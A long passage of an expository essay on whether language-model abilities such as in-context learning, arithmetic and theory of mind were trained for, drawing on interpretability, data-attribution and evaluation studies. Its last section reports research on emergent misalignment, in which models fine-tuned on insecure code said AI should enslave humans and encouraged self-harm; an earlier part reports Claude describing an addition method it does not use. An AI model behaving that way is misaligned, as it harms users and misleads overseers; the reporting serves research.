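### Which senses of "not trained for" survive

Whether in-context learning was unintended depends on the model. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to see whether this ability would grow with size, so "unintended" doesn't fit GPT-3 well. It fits newer language models even less, since developers often include instructions with worked answers in the pretraining data. The label is much more plausible for Evo2, whose training had no explicit signal for learning from examples.

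The claim that in-context learning was *not demonstrated* is false for the general ability to continue a pattern in text. Parallel structures in the training data demonstrate this ability constantly, and removing them makes models worse at it. The claim still holds for particular tasks. It is very unlikely that Evo2's genomes contained a series of eight-letter strings in which every second string repeated the one before it with the first letter moved to the end, or that GPT-3's training text contained Pan and colleagues' randomly assigned codes. Researchers can also look for undemonstrated tasks by showing a vintage model examples of Python.

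*Not rewarded* is the weakest of the three claims. Looking back at earlier text improves predictions so often that training selects for it in Sober's sense, and features such as clustering and parallel phrases make it even more useful. But pretraining rewarded this ability only on the patterns in the training data, so when a model applies it to an arbitrary new rule, pretraining had not rewarded success on that particular rule.

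## Whether arithmetic is recalled or computed

A model that gets a sum right may have computed the answer, or it may have seen that sum before. We can tell which more easily in arithmetic than in most skills, because we can count the possible problems. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, a million for numbers below 1,000, and 10 billion for numbers below 100,000. The web could easily contain all the sums in the first group, but not all those in the last.

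### GPT-3's sums

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. A typical question was "What is 48 plus 76?", and only an exact answer counted. These are the few-shot scores:

| Problem | Score |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
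| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25% to 26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9% to 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

The next largest model in the family, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time.

Scores fall as the numbers get longer, which fits both explanations, because longer sums are rarer in text and take more steps to compute. The 9% score on five-digit problems is better evidence of computation than the 100% on two-digit ones. GPT-3 could recall 9% of all five-digit sums only if it had seen hundreds of millions of them with their answers.

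Brown and colleagues also searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit test problems in two written forms, for example "348 + 276 =" and "348 plus 276". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so the 17 matches could explain very few of its correct answers. It also did better at subtraction, where the search found fewer matches.

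A search for two forms of an addition misses many others. A school worksheet may print the numbers in a column, an invoice may list $348 and $276 above a total of $624, and a ledger may show a running balance. The search would also miss "the sum of 348 and 276" and "276 + 348 =". But even if it missed nine out of ten copies, the training data would have contained only about 170 of the 2,000 additions. More importantly, the search misses lessons that explain addition with other numbers, which could help a model learn to add even though they can't help it recall 348 + 276.

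Brown and colleagues also argued that GPT-3's frequent mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, suggested it was trying to do the calculation. If someone adds 348 and 276 and forgets to carry the 1 from 8 + 6, the answer is 614 instead of 624. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this explanation on the open model GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers to two-digit sums, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't significantly more common. GPT-3 may have been different, but an answer that looks like a missed carry doesn't show that a model was carrying.

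A model can also learn to solve new sums without learning a general rule for addition. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, trained the language model BART on additions in which both numbers and the answer had three digits. After about 1,600 examples, BART got 99% of new problems of the same kind right, so it wasn't just repeating sums it had seen. But a version with perfect accuracy on those problems got only 15 of 1,500 right when at least one of the numbers had two digits, and none of 1,500 when the answer had four digits.

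Wang and colleagues also tried a few sums on GPT-3. It correctly gave 99999999 as the sum of 12345678 and 87654321, but it gave the same answer when they removed the last digit of the second number, which changes the sum to 21111110. The first sum is a popular curiosity, so GPT-3 probably recalled the answer. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can recall some answers even if it computes others.

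### Common numbers and rare ones

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in its training data. If a model computes its answers, we might expect it to multiply by both numbers about equally well.

They could check this because GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public 800 GB collection of text. They counted how often each number appeared in it and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. Then they tested GPT-J on 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications, each combining a first number below 100 with a second number from 1 to 50. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth of the numbers, or pairs, and the least common tenth.

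| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap by frequency of first number | Gap by frequency of first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 82.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points | 31.0 points |

Razeghi and colleagues argue that searching for exact phrases, as was done for GPT-3's sums, is therefore not enough to rule out an effect of the training data. The gaps are too large to ignore, but it is less clear whether they come from recall.

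Recall would explain why the gap is larger when we count how often the first number appears near the answer. If GPT-J had seen "24" near "432" many times, it might remember that 24 times 18 is 432. But a model that had learned a method would also have had more practice with common numbers. Students who use the 12 times table every day will be faster and more accurate with it than with the 17 times table, even if they know long multiplication. Either recall or practice could also explain McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 was better with the common temperature formula than with a rare one.

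Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by almost any method. Razeghi and colleagues say they aren't making a causal claim and may have missed such confounders. Testing whether frequency itself matters would require training models on text in which 23 is as common as 24.

Frequency seems to matter less, though, when there is an easy rule to learn. For multiplication with two examples, the gap of 77.6 points between the most common and rarest numbers means that accuracy on the rarest was at most 22%. For addition, if accuracy on the most common numbers was at least average, accuracy on the rarest was at least 71%. So GPT-J could add fairly well even with rare numbers, while its multiplication looks much more like recall from a partly memorized times table. With 16 examples, it also converted decades to years perfectly for both common and rare numbers,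 a task that only requires adding a zero.

### Following a sum through a model

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it calculates. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four open models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which components changed the answer. Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, answers "226 − 68 =" roughly like this:

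1. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign.
2. In the second half of the network, individual neurons (single units in a layer) respond to patterns in the problem. One responds strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Another might respond when the first number is even.
3. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of all the answers that fit their pattern. The correct answer, 158, fits more of the patterns than its competitors, so it gets the highest total.

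No single neuron needs to encode the answer. If one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165, only 158 is boosted by all three.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern that people can recognize. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, another of the four models, these neurons developed gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

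The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. This seems right for the models they studied, which treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might do something closer to column addition. The researchers also chose which types of pattern to look for, so they may have missed structure that people don't readily see.

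Kantamneni and Tegmark found such structure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and found that all three represent numbers in the shape of a helix, or more exactly several circles that share one straight line. For a number a, the representation combines these quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each T works like a dial that makes one full turn every T numbers. The 10-dial shows the last digit, the 2-dial shows whether the number is even, and the 100-dial shows roughly how large it is. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. For 36 + 59, each unit on the 10-dial is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. On the 100-dial, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342, the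 position of 95.

GPT-J first represents each number as a helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move both representations to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for one number with their fitted helix, they recovered about 86% of the effect of using the real activity. Removing the helix impaired GPT-J's addition about as much as removing everything it stored there about the number.

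This also helps explain why GPT-J's errors were so often exactly 10 too high or too low. Two answers that differ by 10 have the same position on three of the four dials, and GPT-J gives both high scores. But the central step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The evidence was also weaker for Llama, which may use other methods as well.

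The two papers disagree about whether to call this an algorithm, but they may be describing much of the same mechanism. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 is one of the heuristics in the first account and a neuron that reads the 10-dial in the second. In either case, the models neither look up whole sums in a table nor carry digits the way children learn to at school.

### When a model explains its method

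Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers identified parts of two paths that the model uses at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

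The second path contains a small lookup table, so the model does recall that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as a person doing column addition does. Remembering the 100 such pairs of digits is enough to get the last digit of any sum. The distinction between recall and computation is therefore partly a matter of scale. Claude seems to recall small facts and combine them to answer problems it may never have seen.

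When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned this explanation by imitating people's, but had to find its own way of adding in a single step. Web text describes the carrying method thousands of times and shows sums with their answers even more often. Claude apparently learned to explain addition from the descriptions and to add from the solved sums, without using the method it describes. The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

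The model's method of addition seems to be *not demonstrated*, because no textbook tells readers to estimate a sum and look up its last digit in parallel, or to place numbers on a helix. Some people will say this makes addition an emergent ability after all. But the training data demonstrated the task, and training *rewarded* finding a method that works, because every correct sum lowers the loss. The same is true of the board representation in Othello-GPT.

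Training also rewards addition in text that doesn't teach arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers found that the part of Claude that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, a spreadsheet of costs, and academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and Claude can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. A model that can add will predict this citation better, even though a search of the training data for "36 plus 1959" would not find it.

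So if a model uses a method that its training data never describes, that isn't good evidence that it wasn't trained for the ability. A child who learns to catch a ball through years of practice doesn't know how her brain predicts its path, but we wouldn't say that catching emerged without practice. Finding the method is still worthwhile because it refutes the claim that the model only retrieves answers, and it helps us predict where the model will fail, as the dials do for errors of 10.

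### Tracing answers back to documents

Rogers and Luccioni complained that researchers had no way to relate a model's output to the evidence in its training text. Data attribution is an attempt to provide one. Ablating one document at a time would be the most direct approach, but it is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence of a document = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

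Here ∇L describes how the document's loss changes with each weight, and ∇f does the same for the answer we want to explain. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. The document has a large positive influence if training on it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. It ranks 5 million passages from the pretraining data by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions ask for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps, so the task differs from adding two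 numbers in a single step.

Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions in the 500 most influential passages for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The highly ranked passages showed how to solve such problems. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 passages included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed.

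For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found that the sample of 5 million passages did contain answers to individual steps, but those answers weren't influential. Their low influence is less convincing evidence of computation for very simple arithmetic, because thousands of pages probably show that 7 − 4 = 3. If a model has memorized a fact from thousands of copies, removing any one will hardly matter, so none will rank highly. The slope questions are better evidence, since few pages are likely to use the same four coordinates.

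Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small sample of the pretraining data, and they ignored the data used for fine-tuning. They accept that a rare but important passage could be missing from the sample and that models sometimes retrieve memorized solutions.

The method may also detect similar formatting rather than similar reasoning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared how training on each version would change a model's weights. The changes had a similarity of about 0.4 for different tasks in the same kind of format, and about zero for the same task in different kinds of format. Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples, and they point out that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. Ruis and colleagues had also repeated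 their experiment with questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between them, though they did find that formatting explained some of the correlation between the real questions.

The safest check is still to remove the data and train again. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this with small models whose training data they controlled completely. Half of the data was web text and half was artificial arithmetic in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", explanations in words, and computer code. The arithmetic included problems with multiplication followed by addition, but none with addition followed by multiplication. The test used only the missing order, as in (7 + 45) * 3.

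A model with 152 million weights solved all 200 test problems, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. Lee and colleagues then went back to a point in training when the larger model could solve only 17, and continued from there with one form of arithmetic removed:

| Removed from training | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of the same size | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
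| Single facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so removing them may have taken away practice with the format as well as the arithmetic. Even so, the model clearly solved a kind of problem that its data never contained, and its ability to do so depended on closely related worked examples.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores could predict what happens when data is removed. The predictions were very accurate over short stretches of training, but barely better than chance over a full run. The ranking of individual pieces of text in one run hardly predicted their ranking in another, and only the patterns for whole categories of text were consistent across runs. Their method differs from that of Ruis and colleagues, so their results don't refute the earlier one. But they do suggest that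 the finding that procedures matter is more trustworthy than any list of the particular pages that taught a model to calculate.

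## Whether theory-of-mind results reflect familiar stories

Researchers can count the possible sums, so they can estimate how many a model could have seen. They can't do this for stories about people, and a story can be new in every detail but still follow a familiar plot. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that language models pass tests designed to show when children begin to understand other people's beliefs.

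Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want or feel, and to predict what they will do as a result. Psychologists usually test it with false-belief tasks, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In one example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. John comes home and wants to play with the cat, and the person being tested must say where he will look for it.

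John last saw the cat in the basket, and nobody has told him that it is now in the box, so he will look in the basket. Young children often say he will look in the box, because they know the cat is there. In the other common version, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

### Forty new stories

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) proposed that an ability like theory of mind can arise as a by-product of training on language. The first version had a bolder title, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. PNAS published the final version in 2024.

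A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 20 stories of each kind in August 2021. Kosinski later revised them and added three controls for each, in which the character's belief should be true. In the controls for the cat story, John watches Mark move the cat, Mark phones him about the move, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, with the basket and the box swapped. After every story, the model had to complete one sentence about where the cat was and another about where John would look. It solved a task only if it got all 16 completions right, which random choices between basket and box would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts.

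| Model | Date | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models | 2018–2020 | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | January 2022 | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | November 2022 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% |

GPT-4's score was about the average for six-year-olds in a review of 178 studies, although Kosinski marked the models more strictly than psychologists usually mark children. The strict marking also exaggerates the jump in the last row. If we treat the 16 answers in each task as independent, a model that solves 20% of tasks gets about 90% of individual answers right, and one that solves 75% gets about 98% right. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for arithmetic.

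Davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks, but only 60% after Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and 20% after he added the controls. Much of its early success must have come from something simpler than tracking beliefs, such as expecting the character to be wrong. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, so that explanation can't account for most of it.

### An old plot with new details

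Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in 2023 that GPT-3 "has almost certainly read about this experiment again and again and again" (quoted in the notes of Bjarnason, 2023, a web developer). Psychologists have published studies of false-belief tasks for four decades, and these normally print the stories and explain the right answers.

Kosinski replies that his stories were new, and that a memorized solution wouldn't fit the controls and reversed versions unless the model could adapt it. But he accepts that the training text contained similar material, and calls such exposure "inevitable and central to our argument", because he thinks models learn about beliefs from text full of characters who hold false ones. He and his critics disagree about whether models learned from that text to track beliefs or only to recognize a plot.

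Changing the details of a test story does little to rule out that a model is relying on a familiar plot. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, compare a story about a bottle of beer labeled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". The stories share few words, but their sentences match almost one for one. Someone who knew how the first story ends could finish the second without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

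### Small changes to the stories

If a model has learned a plot, it should fail when a small change makes the usual ending wrong. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made eight such changes to two of Kosinski's stories and tested GPT-3.5, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's paper, on the results. The table shows the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer when asked what the character thinks.

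| Change | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it's popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | where John left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | where John left it | 97% |
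| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | where John left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | where John left it | 99% |

Even an extra space in the prompt may change the model's answer. In the transparent-bag version, Ullman also asked the model to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, and it favored popcorn. In an earlier version of the paper, the model had favored chocolate, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space.

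Ullman argues that these failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly and then completely fails on 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorized the easy ones rather than conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

Kosinski answers that a few examples chosen from two of his 40 tasks don't show how often a model fails. He adds that no number of failures can prove an ability is absent, and that a model might get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. Some of Ullman's stories are also confusing. The story in which Mark phones John still ends by saying that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away".

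### Clever Hans

Shapira and colleagues answered the first of these points by measuring how often models failed. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to hints its owner gave without meaning to. They applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories to make a set of 183 questions, and tested several GPT models. These are the results for stories in which an object moves:

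| Story | GPT-3 davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the other person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Object on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original false-belief questions right, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. But it did worse than the older model on all three changes in the table, and got every question wrong on two of them. GPT-4 might show this pattern if it had learned the standard plot more thoroughly than the older model, but it shouldn't if it were simply better at reasoning about beliefs.

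Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People rarely write stories in which someone looks for a thing and finds it in plain sight, so surprising endings are more common in text. Developers had also trained the newer models to be helpful, which may have led the models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that nobody can read.

GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks but scored zero here, probably because Kosinski states outright in his controls that John was in the room or that Mark told him. With a glass box, the model has to infer that John will see the cat. That would fit Kosinski's point about transparency, though working out what someone can see is a large part of working out what they believe.

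Shapira and colleagues also say that claims of emergence are "unfalsifiable" without access to the training data. To show that theory of mind appeared spontaneously, researchers would have to rule out that the model was trained on related datasets, online descriptions of the tests, or users' conversations with it. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included material from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that contains one of the six theory-of-mind datasets Shapira and colleagues used.

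In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 PNAS letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues think the sudden improvement in newer models makes it likely that developers trained them explicitly on theory-of-mind tasks. They propose testing models on stories with transparent containers, where the character can see what is inside. A model trained on the standard pattern should wrongly attribute a false belief to the character. But a model could also learn this mistake from ordinary text about these experiments, so making it wouldn't show that developers had trained the model on the tasks.

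### The same tests for people

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this by giving 757 people stories with similar changes. GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the changes. So a wrong answer about one of these stories isn't enough to show that a reader lacks theory of mind.

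The main part of the study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests, running each model in 15 separate sessions. People and models got nearly everything right on the standard false-belief task. GPT-4 scored higher than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories in which characters lie or mislead each other.

For every test that was already public, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, so it probably wasn't repeating memorized answers. But it could still have learned the plots, because the new items kept the old logic.

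The faux pas test was the only one on which GPT-4 did worse than people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 often replied that this wasn't clear from the story. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it could draw the inference but often didn't commit to it when asked the original question.

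LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test with a nearly perfect score, but it did so by always giving the same answer. In the original test, the speaker never knows that the remark is offensive. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the stories, including some that implied the speaker did know. LLaMA2 answered these no differently from neutral versions, and it said that every story contained an offensive remark.

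They also point out that a false-belief task may be hard for people for a reason that doesn't apply to models. People have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. If a model has no point of view of its own, it has nothing to set aside, so equal scores may not reflect equal ability.

### Whether language is enough

If a model does track beliefs, could it have learned to do so from text alone? Psychologists have asked a similar question about children. On one view, children learn about other minds partly from language, including verbs such as "know" and "believe" and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". Kosinski cites a study of people learning a new sign language as evidence that those with little exposure to language are slower to understand false beliefs. But children also watch and play with other people, so the effect of language is hard to isolate.

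Because a language model learns only from language, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used GPT-3 to test how much language could teach. They wrote 12 new stories in which someone moves an object, each in 16 versions. The main character watches the move in half of the versions and is out of the room in the other half. Every version mentions each location twice, and the order varies, so counting words or picking the last place mentioned wouldn't work.

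GPT-3 chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than GPT-3's, and GPT-3's predictions couldn't fully account for people's answers. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language can explain some but not all of our sensitivity to other people's beliefs.

People scored 82.7% after Trott and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly for failing questions about where the object had really been. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, the score was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The higher figure is probably the better estimate, because the researchers had planned the stricter rule in advance and many of the wrong answers suggested inattention.

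A more serious problem with the GPT-3 figure is that the model in the main analysis had also been instruction-tuned. When Trott and colleagues had models write the next word themselves, this version scored 73.4%, while the base model of the same size scored 60.4%. The smallest models did no better than chance. So the evidence that these models learned belief tracking from ordinary text is fairly weak. GPT-3 was also trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, which makes it a poor guide to what children could learn from language. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which extends this kind of test to 41 open models, adds that not all of the evidence from people is causal.

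One of their smaller findings shows how a model might learn something about beliefs from text. GPT-3 leaned toward the object's old location after "Sean thinks the book is in the", and toward its real location after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Writers often say that someone "thinks" something when it isn't true. Nobody labeled those sentences as examples of false belief, but a model that learns the pattern will predict the next word better.

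If language is enough, models learned to track beliefs from text without any labeled examples. The ability would be *not intended*, at least in early models, but the training text would have demonstrated it and the loss would have rewarded it. This fits Kosinski's explanation to PsyPost (2025) that a model has to model the psychological processes behind what people write in order to predict it. As with Sutskever's detective novel, understanding would help a model predict the text, but so would knowing how such stories usually end.

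### Beliefs, actions and outdated photographs

These scores are now out of date, and Kosinski expected later models to outperform people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more reliable on such tests, which matches o1's improvement on rare ciphers. But a higher score on a known test doesn't show what a model learned. Ullman warned in 2023 that once researchers publish a systematic set of variations, a model can train on enough of them to pass.

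Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that Kosinski's results seemed to present a controversial choice. Either theory of mind had emerged in language models, or the classic tests don't measure it. Ullman had already argued that we can reject both conclusions. A test can be valid for children but not for models, because we have independent reasons to think children aren't matching patterns from billions of words. His argument seems right, but it means researchers need evidence about how a model reaches its answers.

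Researchers have suggested several ways to test whether models are relying on familiar stories. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing easy questions with hard ones, and judging a model by its score on its worst group of questions rather than its average score. Trott and colleagues borrow an idea from animal research and vary why someone can't see. Closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head look quite different, so a subject that treats them alike probably has some general idea of not seeing. Pang and colleagues want tasks whose whole pattern differs from anything in the published literature. In newer tests, models must also change someone's beliefs, through persuasion in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) and through planning and action in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026).

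Researchers have also checked whether a model's answers about beliefs fit its answers about actions. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) found that models could follow characters' beliefs in stories but had trouble using those beliefs to decide what to do. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as a consistent model of how mental states cause behavior, whether or not it resembles the human one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to people's judgments in a simple task but failed at a logically equivalent one. The actions it predicted often didn't match the mental states it inferred. This mismatch is hard to explain if both answers came from one general understanding of minds, and much easier to explain if GPT-4o learned them from different kinds of text.

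The most direct evidence about familiar stories comes from studying the models' internals. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads respond similarly to John's outdated belief about the cat, to an outdated photograph, which involves no one's point of view, and to a task about aliasing (when two names refer to the same stored data) that doesn't use natural language.

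This model doesn't seem to rely only on remembering how false-belief stories end, but much of what it uses isn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has mechanisms just for beliefs. Their result widens the range of text from which a model could have learned the skill. That range includes any document in which a map, a note or a photograph no longer matches the facts, even if the document never mentions what anyone thinks.

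## Broad misconduct after narrow fine-tuning

Nobody can read all of a language model's pretraining data, so it is hard to be sure which text enabled it to add numbers or follow a character's beliefs. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, is easier to study because researchers can read all the data and compare the model before and after. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to do one narrow thing badly made it behave badly in many other situations, which they called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' or users' interests, so "emergent" here describes a disposition rather than an ability.

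### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply whose code had a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study by Turner and colleagues, lists some of the results. The models encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans, and made sexist remarks.

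Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the controls in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and there was "basically" none when the training examples had the user ask for insecure code and give a reason. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this second control as insecure code framed as educational. The team also compared the model trained on insecure code with a jailbroken model, which no longer refuses harmful requests. The two behaved very differently, and the model trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

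The educational control is the most informative. Flawed code alone evidently doesn't produce the effect, since the model can learn to write it on request and stay well behaved. Showing a class an insecure program is helpful, but slipping the same program into a client's website is careless or malicious.

How often the models misbehave depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions. A critical reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* commented that one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only 4% to 5% of the time in the original study and 6% in Turner and colleagues' replication. The reader added that the higher rates came from hand-picked questions or from requiring answers formatted as Python, which made the test more like the training data.

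Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misconduct in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports than in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Turner and colleagues reached a rate of 40% with a model of 14 billion weights whose answers were almost always coherent. So the effect isn't limited to code, and because its rate varies with the training data, a single figure for it would mean little.

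### Absent from one dataset, present in another

Rogers and Luccioni thought it nearly impossible to show that a model had no training data for something it does. This is easy to show for the fine-tuning stage, because none of the 6,000 examples contains an opinion about ruling the world or a conversation about the worth of human beings. Betley and colleagues also surveyed experts before publishing, who found the result highly unexpected. This is better evidence of surprise than most claims of emergence have.

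But GPT-4o had already been pretrained on web text, which contains many villains, swindlers and people who give terrible advice. A critic can therefore argue that fine-tuning taught the model nothing about hostility and only made it more likely to write as a hostile character it had learned in pretraining.

A simplified calculation shows how a few thousand lines of code could do this. Suppose a model treats each reply as the work of either a helpful assistant or a malicious one, and initially assigns a 99% probability to the helpful one. Suppose a helpful assistant's code has an unmentioned flaw 5% of the time, and a malicious assistant's code 60% of the time. Each flawed reply multiplies the odds of malice by 12, so three of them raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,728:99, a probability of about 95%. If the user had asked for flawed code to show a class, both assistants would have supplied it,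 and the odds would have stayed at 1:99.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent and doesn't literally update odds like this, but a shift toward the malicious character would make every flawed reply more predictable, so training would favor it.

### Characters inside GPT-4o

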